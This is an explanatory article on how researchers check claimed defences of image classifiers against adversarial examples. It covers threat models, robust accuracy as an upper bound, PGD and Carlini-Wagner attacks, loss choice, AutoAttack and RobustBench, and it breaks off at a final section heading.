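# How claimed defences of image classifiers against adversarial examples are checked

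## What a defence claims and what a check must show

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier misclassifies it. The changed image usually looks the same as the original to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change that most increased the network's prediction error and found that a hardly perceptible one was enough to make it misclassify the image. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different images, so an attacker may not need access to the network under attack.

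An ordinary classifier has practically no resistance to adversarial examples. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested a standard network on CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour images in ten classes. The network labelled 94.78% of the unmodified test images correctly, but 0% under an attack that kept changes to the images within the usual size limit. They regard the problem as unsolved after a decade of work.

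A defence is a classifier, or an addition to one, that its developers claim resists adversarial examples. Three kinds are common. In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) frames this as a two-level optimisation problem. Detection adds a test that flags suspicious images so that the system can refuse to classify them. Purification puts a filter, such as a denoiser, in front of the classifier to remove the adversarial change.

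Most such claims have not lasted. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that other researchers quickly find errors in most papers that propose a defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them. Almost all of the papers proposing these defences had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence.

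### The definition, and what 8/255 means

Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct class and $f(x)$ for the class that the classifier outputs. An adversarial example is an image $x' = x + \delta$ that satisfies two conditions:

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the change, or perturbation, and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the perturbation bound, the largest change allowed. The result must also be a valid image, with no value darker than black or brighter than white. The subscript $p$ names the way of measuring size. Two measures dominate the literature:

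$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The l-infinity norm, or maximum norm, is the largest change to any single value. The l-2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, so a limit on it restricts all the changes together.

A colour image holds three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255. An l-infinity bound of 8/255 lets the attacker change each number by at most 8, so a red value of 100 can end anywhere between 92 and 108. Papers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, where 8/255 is about 0.031. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and the attacker may change all of them at once.

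An l-2 bound of 0.5 instead lets the attacker change a single number by half its range, or every number by a little over two steps. Changing all 3,072 numbers by eight steps gives an l-2 distance of about 1.74, well above the bound. A defence that resists attacks under one measure therefore does not necessarily resist them under the other.

Both bounds are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, adopted 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. These figures are meant to be small enough that the picture's true class stays the same everywhere within the bound. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) criticises the use of l-infinity bounds as high as 0.6 in DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. At an l-infinity bound of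 0.5, an attacker can already turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess.

A result at one bound is also a poor guide to results at others. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the l-2 bound on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Frontiers*, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. They recommend measuring accuracy over a range of bounds. Most published claims still cover only one bound, and a check has to start from the claim as stated.

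### The threat model

The bound is one part of a threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence.

The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). A targeted attack is harder to achieve, so a defence that withstands untargeted attacks also withstands targeted ones, and researchers who propose a defence should test it against untargeted attacks. Papers that attack defences sometimes use targeted attacks instead. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) did so on ImageNet, where mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much.

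For image classifiers, the attacker's capability is normally defined by a distance measure and a value of epsilon. The two main levels of knowledge are white-box and black-box. A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs, or makes adversarial examples on another model and hopes they also fool the target. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities, and includes a grey-box attacker with partial knowledge.

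A claimed defence can be tested only if the claim specifies how much the attacker may change the image and what the attacker knows. The claim that a classifier "resists adversarial examples" specifies neither. If the attacker may do anything, the claim is trivially false, because the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck. If the authors may set the limits afterwards, they can dismiss every successful attack by saying that the change was too large or the attacker knew too much, so no experiment could contradict them. A claim such as "60% of the CIFAR-10 test images stay correctly classified under any change of at most 8/255, against an attacker who knows everything about the model" avoids both problems because it sets the limits in advance.

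The assumption that the attacker knows how a defence works comes from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works and only a small key stays secret. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to defences and set two conditions on anything the defender keeps secret: the defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system.

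A defence can rely on its random noise staying secret if it adds new noise to each image, because an attacker may know the distribution of the noise but cannot know the next draw. If the defence instead adds one fixed random vector to the classifier's output, an attacker can recover that vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

A defence that resists a white-box attacker also resists a black-box attacker, who knows strictly less, but the reverse does not hold. An attacker who does not know that a defence exists is weaker still. Carlini and Wagner used that setting in 2017 only to show that some defences failed even there. They later regretted not saying so, because other authors had begun to cite their paper to justify testing against nothing stronger.

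### Robust accuracy as an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every allowed change. For $n$ test images,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. One wrong answer anywhere in the allowed region loses the whole image.

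This is a worst case, and random testing is a poor guide to it. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An attacker searches for the failure instead of sampling at random.

Nobody can compute the worst case exactly for a network of useful size. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can change by at most 8/255, each has up to 17 possible values, and the number of possible images has nearly 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Testers therefore run attacks, typically variants of projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image step by step in the direction that raises the classifier's error.

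A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. If an attack finds adversarial examples for 30 out of 100 images, the robust accuracy is at most 70%. For the other 70 images, either no adversarial example exists within the bound, or one exists and the attack missed it. The attack may have taken too few steps or contained a bug, or the defence may have caused gradient masking, in which the gradients do not lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist. Scionis and colleagues likewise point out that a high robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the usual fixed set of four attacks, may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the figure alone is not enough to tell which.

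Robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack can only lower it. (A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, called a certificate.) Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to show only one way past the defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. A successful attack is also easy to confirm, since anybody with the model can run the altered image through it and measure the distance from the original. A failed attack has no comparable test. Its value as evidence for the defence depends on how good the attack was and how hard somebody tried, and even many failed attacks do not prove that the defence is robust.

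### Taking the worst result for each image

Different attacks often succeed on different images, so how they are combined matters. For example, a classifier might label ten test images correctly when they are clean, but attack A fools it on images 1 to 4, and attack B fools it on images 3 to 6.

| | Images lost | Images still correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A alone | 1–4 | 5–10 | 60% |
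| Attack B alone | 3–6 | 1, 2, 7–10 | 60% |
| Worst result per image | 1–6 | 7–10 | 40% |

An attacker who has both methods can try both on every image, so the right figure is 40%. Even that is only an upper bound, because a third attack might succeed on images 7 to 10.

Averaging the two attacks would give 60%. Adding an attack C that never works would raise the average to 73%, so worse testing would make the same defence look stronger. DEEPSEC averaged results in this way, and also across different threat models. Carlini explained that its score described an attacker who picks a threat model at random, then picks one of the available attacks at random, and gives up if that attack fails. No real attacker would behave like this, so the score is useless as a measure of security.

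Different attacks can give very different accuracy figures for the same defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran four attacks on a CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues that had a clean accuracy of 79.28%. One attack failed on every image, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, while the others reduced it to 39.99%, 32.34% and 20.44%. The average of the four is 43%, but only 18.50% of images were classified correctly under all four attacks. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4%.

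Carlini and colleagues concede that the gap between the best single attack and the combination is often smaller than the two points here. They still prefer the per-image figure, partly because it avoids statements that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y.

### Staying inside the threat model

An attack breaks a defence only if it meets every condition of the defence's own threat model. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to resist l-2 changes of at most 1.5. A critic who produces adversarial examples with an l-infinity change below 0.1 has learned something useful about the system, perhaps that it has little practical value, but has not refuted the claim unless those examples also lie within the l-2 bound. A check tests only whether the claim is true, so it does not settle the dispute among researchers over how well small-norm limits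 describe real attackers, and therefore how much such a claim is worth.

Athalye and colleagues followed this rule by staying within the threat model, though they remark that it is often easy to find imperceptible adversarial examples outside it. They could therefore conclude that the defenders' claims were false under the threat model the defenders had chosen.

Under this rule, a check must respect the conditions of the claim, but the defender cannot choose the attack method. For instance, a defender cannot stipulate that the attacker will use PGD and stop after 100 steps. Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

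The testers first write down the claim and its threat model, obtain the code and trained weights, and reproduce the published accuracy figures. They then run the standard attacks and test whether those attacks are too weak for this defence. Next, they study how the defence works and build an adaptive attack against it. Finally, they verify the result by feeding every adversarial example to the complete, unaltered defence, measuring each example's distance from the original image, and counting the worst outcome for each image.

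## Standard attacks and how to run them

### Reproducing the published figures

The tester first obtains the defenders' code and trained weights, runs the classifier on unmodified test images, and compares its clean accuracy with the published figure. If the classifier has no randomness and the tester uses the whole test set, the two figures should agree almost exactly. If they don't, the tester has probably loaded the wrong weights or prepared the images incorrectly, and any attack would be testing a different model from the published one.

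Image preparation is a common source of error. Many classifiers first normalise the image by subtracting an average from each pixel value and dividing by a typical spread. If the spread is 0.25, a change of 8/255 in the image becomes a change of 32/255 after normalisation. A tester who applies the 8/255 limit to the normalised values therefore allows a change of only 2/255 in the actual image, which makes the defence look much stronger than it is. Croce and colleagues list custom normalisations among the reasons why fitting published models into one framework takes so long. They also had to correct their own image preparation in May 2022, when they stopped resizing and cropping a set of ImageNet pictures that were already the right size. The correction swapped the top two models in RobustBench's ranking for ordinary image damage such as fog.

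Next, the tester repeats the defenders' own attack with the same bound, settings and test images, and confirms the published robust accuracy before changing anything. If a new attack then gives a lower number, the difference is due to the new attack. Without this step, the lower number could instead come from a mistake in the set-up.

Using the same images matters because small samples are noisy. In a demonstration included with the RobustBench software, a defended model has a clean accuracy of 92% on 50 CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy on all 10,000 test images is 89.69%. For a robust accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 7 points with 50 images, 1.5 points with 1,000 and 0.5 points with 10,000. A three-point gap on a few dozen images is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

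Sometimes the weights are not available. When Croce and Hein collected defences for their 2020 re-evaluation, several developers did not reply or could not supply a model or code. If Croce and Hein had code but no weights, they retrained the network. A result on a retrained network is weaker evidence against the claim, because the original network might have behaved differently. The claimed accuracy can also be hard to determine. For one group of models, the paper showed robust accuracy only in plots, so Croce and Hein had to estimate the claimed values from tables in a later version.

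### Projected gradient descent

PGD, the basic attack, needs a loss, written $L(x, y)$, which is a number that grows as the classifier's output for image $x$ moves away from the correct class $y$. Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights. PGD leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the image. Under an l-infinity bound, one step is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

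The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, whether raising that number would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every number with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount, the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings the image back into the allowed region. It returns any number that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to that limit, and any number outside the valid range to the nearest end of the range. Under an l-2 bound, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs.

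A small linear classifier shows the arithmetic. Suppose an "image" has only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the classifier decides by the margin

$$m(a, b) = 2a - b - 0.4$$

The classifier is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. For the input $(a, b)$ = (0.5, 0.4), the margin is 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the classifier is correct. The attacker may change each number by at most 0.1. Since the margin rises with $a$ and falls with $b$, the attacker lowers $a$ and raises $b$. One step of size 0.1 gives (0.4, 0.5), where the margin is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the classifier is wrong.

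The margin fell by 0.3, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (2 + 1). No other change within the bound lowers it further, so for a linear classifier a single full-size step finds the exact worst case. The same formula explains why small changes do so much damage to real images, where the small contributions from thousands of inputs add up.

In a neural network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that is right at the start may be wrong halfway to the limit. PGD therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, while the fast gradient sign method takes only one step. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, which he later replaced with the 2019 guide, Carlini (2018) warned against relying on the single-step method. Its inventors meant it to demonstrate a property of networks, and a network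 can learn to make the gradient point the wrong way close to each image while remaining just as vulnerable a little further out.

### Step size, number of steps and restarts

The linear example also shows how PGD can miss an adversarial example. With a step size of 0.025, the margin falls by 0.075 at each step, from 0.2 to 0.125, 0.05, −0.025 and −0.1. A tester who stops after two steps sees a positive margin and counts the image as robust, although a third step would have caused a misclassification. The number of steps times the step size must be at least the distance to the limit, and for a real network it should be several times that distance.

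Carlini recommended 1,000 steps as a safe starting point. He wrote that 10 or 100 can be enough, but only with much more care. On CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255 and a step size of 1, he had always seen the attack converge within 1,000 steps, meaning that further steps no longer increased its success. To check for convergence, the tester plots success against the number of steps and checks that the curve flattens. If it is still rising at the last step, the attack stopped too early.

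Running PGD for more steps does not make up for a badly chosen step size. Croce and Hein ran a version of PGD for 1,000 steps on four well-known defended models, with seven fixed step sizes from $\varepsilon/100$ to $2\varepsilon$. The loss stopped rising after a few steps except at extremely small step sizes, which did not give better final results. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. A flat loss curve shows only that the attack has stopped improving with those settings.

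The best step size also varies from one defence to another. In a wider comparison, Croce and Hein found that $\varepsilon/4$ with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. On a few defences, a step of $2\varepsilon$ worked better than anything smaller. A step that large can move the image from one side of the allowed region to the other, so the attack resembles a random search partly guided by the gradient. They suspect that these defences had made the gradient unsuitable for ordinary step-by-step search. On most other models $2\varepsilon$ was clearly worse, so a tester who tries only one step size may miss a stronger attack.

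Random restarts help when PGD gets stuck, which can happen at a point where every small move lowers the loss even though a higher loss exists elsewhere in the allowed region. The tester runs the attack from several random starting points within the bound and counts the defence as having failed on an image if any run succeeds. Carlini recommended at least ten starting points, and found that random starts can reduce the change needed to fool a classifier by 10%.

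It is unclear how much restarts reveal. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", the 2017 paper that popularised adversarial training with PGD, reported that runs from different starting points ended at similar losses, and argued that PGD therefore comes close to the best any gradient-based attack can do. That may be true of the networks trained for the paper, but it isn't true of every defence, because all the runs share the same loss function and can all fail for the same reason.

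*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) illustrates how much a verdict can depend on the test conditions. Durgule trained three versions of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 28-by-28 greyscale pictures of clothing: one normally, and two with adversarial training at bounds of 0.1 and 0.2. He attacked all three with 20 steps of PGD, using a step size of a quarter of the bound and three random restarts, and counted the worst result for each image.

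| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, bound 0.1 | Robust accuracy, bound 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, bound 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, bound 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The two adversarially trained networks score almost the same at a bound of 0.1 and 60 points apart at 0.2. The 8.35% result at 0.2 does not refute a claim made for 0.1, but it shows why a tester must use exactly the same bound when reproducing a figure.

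Durgule also recorded the loss at every step and found that the average curves of the two adversarially trained networks were similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. He concluded that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness. The comparison is less striking than it sounds, because he drew the curves at a bound of 0.1, where the two networks are about equally robust, but compared them with accuracies at 0.2. The loss curves levelled off before the twentieth step, which he took as a sign that 20 steps were enough for these networks. He did not run AutoAttack, and he tested only one small network design on one dataset.

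### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD limits the size of the change and looks for the highest loss within that limit. The attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017 instead looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that applies as long as the classifier is still right. A constant sets the weight of the penalty, and the attacker searches for the value that gives the smallest successful change.

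The two approaches correspond to two definitions of robustness in the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues. One is the worst loss within a bound, averaged over the test images:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} L(x', y)\Big]$$

The other is the average (or median) distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' \text{ misclassified}} \|x' - x\|\Big]$$

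In the linear example, the margin of 0.2 falls by at most 3 for each unit of l-infinity change, so the smallest successful change is 0.2/3, or about 0.067. Under the l-2 norm it is 0.2/√5, or about 0.089. Both are below 0.1, so the classifier fails at that bound under either norm. It is safe at an l-infinity bound of 0.05.

An attack with no limit on the size of the change should eventually succeed on every image, since it can turn the picture into one of another class. Its success rate is therefore not a useful measure of robustness. Carlini advises reporting the mean or median distance between the original and altered images instead, or plotting the share of images misclassified against that distance. The main practical advantage of an unlimited attack is that this plot gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at every value of epsilon from one run. If the defence is claimed to work only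 at a single epsilon, PGD is usually the more direct test, because it does not keep running to make a successful change smaller.

### Choosing the loss

The classifier produces one raw score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. Write $z_i$ for the score of class $i$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the same one that most developers use for training:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

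This equals the negative logarithm of $p_y$, the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The margin loss, which comes from Carlini and Wagner's work, compares the correct class with its closest rival:

$$\mathrm{Margin} = -z_y + \max_{i \ne y} z_i$$

The margin loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, so raising it moves the input towards an error. Cross-entropy has no fixed threshold that marks an error, and it can rise because many wrong classes each gain a little probability, even if none is close to overtaking the correct one.

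Cross-entropy also has a more serious weakness. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

If the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to 0. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so they round terms that are small enough to exactly 0. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the image stops changing.

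A developer can cause this without making the classifier any more robust. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every decision unchanged, because the highest score is still the highest, but it makes the network look extremely confident. Croce and Hein designed a loss that does not react to such rescaling, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

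Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest score and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third highest. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels in the fraction. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change it either, because the numerator and denominator are both differences. The denominator uses the third-highest score because, with the second-highest, it would equal the numerator for every correctly classified image, and the loss would always be −1 for those images. The formula therefore needs at least three classes.

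The table shows the three losses for a classifier with three classes, where the correct class has the highest score.

| Loss | Scores 5, 3, 1 | Scores 500, 300, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.143 | 0 (to computer precision) |
| Margin | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the second column, the runner-up class has a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which is too small for single-precision arithmetic to represent, so the gradient of cross-entropy is exactly zero. The margin loss still has a useful gradient, although extreme rescaling could in principle cause problems for it too.

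Testing only with attacks on the cross-entropy loss can make a weak defence look robust. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues with 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack achieved very little. When they divided the model's scores by a constant before calculating the loss, the same attack became far more effective. A model by Pang and colleagues classified 93.52% of clean images correctly. It still classified 89.48% correctly under an attack on cross-entropy, but only 0.49% under the same kind of search with the DLR loss and five restarts.

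Such cases are extreme. Across the models trained for l-2 robustness, the choice of loss made only a marginal difference. Cross-entropy also has an advantage against randomised defences, because raising it keeps lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct class. With such a defence, an image that barely crosses the boundary on one run may be classified correctly on the next.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

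A careful tester would try several losses, step sizes and starting points on every defence. Croce and Hein observed that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines often failed to do this well, so they built AutoAttack to remove the need for tuning. It runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed.

Two of the four are forms of Auto-PGD (APGD), which chooses its own step size. It starts with a very large step, $2\varepsilon$, in order to explore the whole allowed region. At fixed checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step. For a run of 100 steps the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early phase is long and the later ones get shorter. APGD halves the step in either of two situations:

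- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

After each halving, the search restarts from the best image found so far, because small steps are most useful close to a good candidate. APGD also uses momentum. It first calculates an ordinary PGD step, $z^{(k+1)}$, and then combines it with the previous movement:

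$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\Big)$$

The tester only has to choose the number of steps. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness, with 100 steps and five restarts each. The table gives the average robust accuracy for APGD and for the fixed setting that most often did best. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

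| Loss | PGD with momentum, step $\varepsilon/4$ | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

On average, replacing cross-entropy gained four or five points and the automatic step size gained one or two. The margin and DLR losses performed similarly on average, but on individual models the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better.

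AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy and then with a targeted form of the DLR loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class. It repeats the targeted attack for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, and any misclassification counts as a success. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes for each image, so the targeted runs together amount to a thorough untargeted attack. Targeting each class separately works better than running a single untargeted attack. For one model by Kim and Wang, the untargeted DLR attack left 48.41% of the images correctly classified, while the targeted version left 35.93%.

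The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest successful change, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat to find a nearby point on the other side. FAB uses the gradients of the scores directly, without a loss function. Croce and Hein report that it often works even on models with masked gradients.

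Square Attack comes last and needs no gradients. It changes the values in a randomly placed square of the image, queries the classifier for its scores, and keeps the change only if it moves the scores closer to a misclassification. It repeats this with new squares for up to 5,000 queries per image. Because it relies only on the classifier's outputs, it can succeed where a defence has made the gradients useless.

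| Attack | Effort per image | Models on which it alone beat the published figure |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 steps | 21 of 49 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 × 100 steps | 45 of 49 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 × 100 steps | 39 of 49 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 17 of 49 |

The targeted DLR attack is the most reliable of the four. It was less than 12 points behind the best attack on every model, whereas APGD with cross-entropy was 89 points behind on one. Square Attack beat the published figure on all nine models for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and was the attack that exposed the weakness of the defence by Xiao and colleagues, even though it looks weak in the table.

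A tester can run only part of the suite for a quick first check. In the 50-image demonstration, Croce and colleagues test an adversarially trained model by Carmon and colleagues. Under an ordinary PGD attack, the model still classifies 58% of the images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy lowers this to 54%, and an untargeted DLR run then fools the model on one more image, lowering it to 52%. The two APGD runs took 17 seconds together. The full suite is a stronger test, but it gives a higher figure of 59.53% on all 10,000 images because the 50 images happened to be harder for the model. The shortened version is useful for finding a broken defence early, but RobustBench uses all four attacks for its rankings.

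### What AutoAttack found in published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. They used the same attack settings throughout and each paper's own perturbation bound. Of the 49 models without randomness, 48 had lower accuracy under attack than published. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One MNIST model fell from a published 64.25% to 0%.

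The only exception was an adversarially trained model by Qin and colleagues, for which AutoAttack found a robust accuracy of 52.84% and the paper reported 52.81%. Qin and colleagues had used a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, or up to 36,000 steps per image. AutoAttack nearly matched their result with at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries.

The results changed the ranking of the defences as well as their scores. The accuracy of the standard adversarially trained model from the 2017 paper fell 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. A later defence by Wang and Zhang fell from a published 66.9% to 26.93%, which turned its lead of about 20 points over the adversarially trained model into a deficit of 17 points.

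Croce and Hein also ran nine evaluations of randomised defences. They averaged the gradient over 20 random draws at each step and left out FAB, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can move them back across it. In all nine evaluations, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure, in seven of them by more than 10 percentage points.

These figures compare a single test with the many different tests used in the papers, some of which covered only part of the test set. That could explain a difference of a point or two, but not 30. AutoAttack's figures are also only upper bounds on robust accuracy. For one MNIST model, AutoAttack gave 93.96% and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so the true value is at most 0.64 points below AutoAttack's figure. Few models come with such a proof, and for the others nobody knows how far AutoAttack's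 figure is from the true value.

### How RobustBench admits and tests defences

RobustBench made this kind of test a standing procedure. Its maintainers, Croce and colleagues, concluded that a standard attack gives reliable results only for certain kinds of classifier, so they accept only entries that meet three conditions.

- The classifier must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the image. A defence that rounds the input to a few coarse levels fails this condition, because a tiny change usually makes no difference to the output. Gradient attacks then do nothing, and the workarounds depend on the defence.
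- The classifier must give the same output every time for the same image. With a randomised defence the answer can change from run to run, so even the definition of robust accuracy is different, and the noise makes standard attacks much less effective.
- The classifier must not solve an optimisation problem for each image, as some purification methods do. Calculating a gradient through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

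According to Croce and colleagues, defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. They make an exception for methods with a mathematical guarantee, some of which rely on randomness. They admit that the restrictions may bias the ranking, and promise to lift them if reliable standard tests appear for the excluded types. They prefer an incomplete ranking to one that includes every defence but badly overstates the robustness of some.

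An earlier project, RobustML, accepted claims without running any standard attack and relied on other researchers to submit their own evaluations. Too few did, so its list never gave a full picture of the field.

Developers who want to enter a defence in RobustBench must have a publicly available paper and give the maintainers the trained weights, though they need not publish the weights. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They can temporarily list a defence based on the developers' own AutoAttack result, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it if the developers never send the weights.

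The ranking has a separate column for results from adaptive attacks. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the column shows the lowest robust accuracy known from any attack, next to the AutoAttack figure. For the top three models in the CIFAR-10 ranking in the 2021 version of the paper, the additional attacks lowered the result by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.06 points. All three models used adversarial training, the type of defence on which AutoAttack has been most reliable.

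AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, and the maintainers flag the entry. Such a drop makes the result look doubtful, because an attack with less information should not find much that the others missed. This rule came from the defence by Xiao and colleagues, where Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop in robust accuracy. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, the robust accuracy fell further, from 18.50% to 7.40%. At the time, this defence was the only flagged model among more than 120 evaluations.

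### Why a fixed suite cannot settle a claim about a new kind of defence

AutoAttack has been tested mainly on deterministic networks with usable gradients. For another adversarially trained network of that type, its result is probably close to what a specialist would find. These tests don't show how well it works against a defence that uses a new mechanism. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers have adjusted and tested all existing attacks only against existing defences, so there is a good chance that these attacks will work badly, or not at all, against a new one. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, recommend it as a minimum test and do not present it as the ultimate attack.

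Carlini argues that there are often thousands of ways to make any fixed attack on a classifier fail without removing the adversarial examples. He compares this to a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. An attack that moves every letter back by 13 breaks it. Moving the letters 14 places instead defeats that attack, but the new cipher is no more secure, because the attacker only has to change one number. Of the more than 200 papers on defences written by 2018, well over half described a defence that worked against existing attacks.

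Developers can also run a fixed suite such as AutoAttack while they are still building a defence. They can try one idea after another until the robust accuracy it measures is high, and some of those ideas will raise that figure only by interfering with the attack. This can happen without bad faith. Croce and colleagues call it overadaptation and give it as their reason for accepting outside attacks.

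Defences that adapt during use show the limits of standard attacks most clearly. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) examines methods that run an optimisation for each new image, either to purify the image or to adjust the model. This optimisation can prevent AutoAttack from working properly, so a high score may only mean that the attack malfunctioned. The restrictions that make a standard test accurate would exclude these methods, and the test's creators worry that such restrictions could hold back useful ideas.

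If AutoAttack breaks a defence, the tester can stop. Otherwise, someone has to study the defence itself. Tramèr and colleagues began by reading each paper for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable despite the paper's own tests, and then built an attack around the most promising explanation. Their attacks succeeded, but they did not conclude that the underlying techniques were worthless. Some versions may well make a classifier more robust, but developers would need to test them with a strong attack designed for the specific defence to show this.

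## Signs that an attack is too weak

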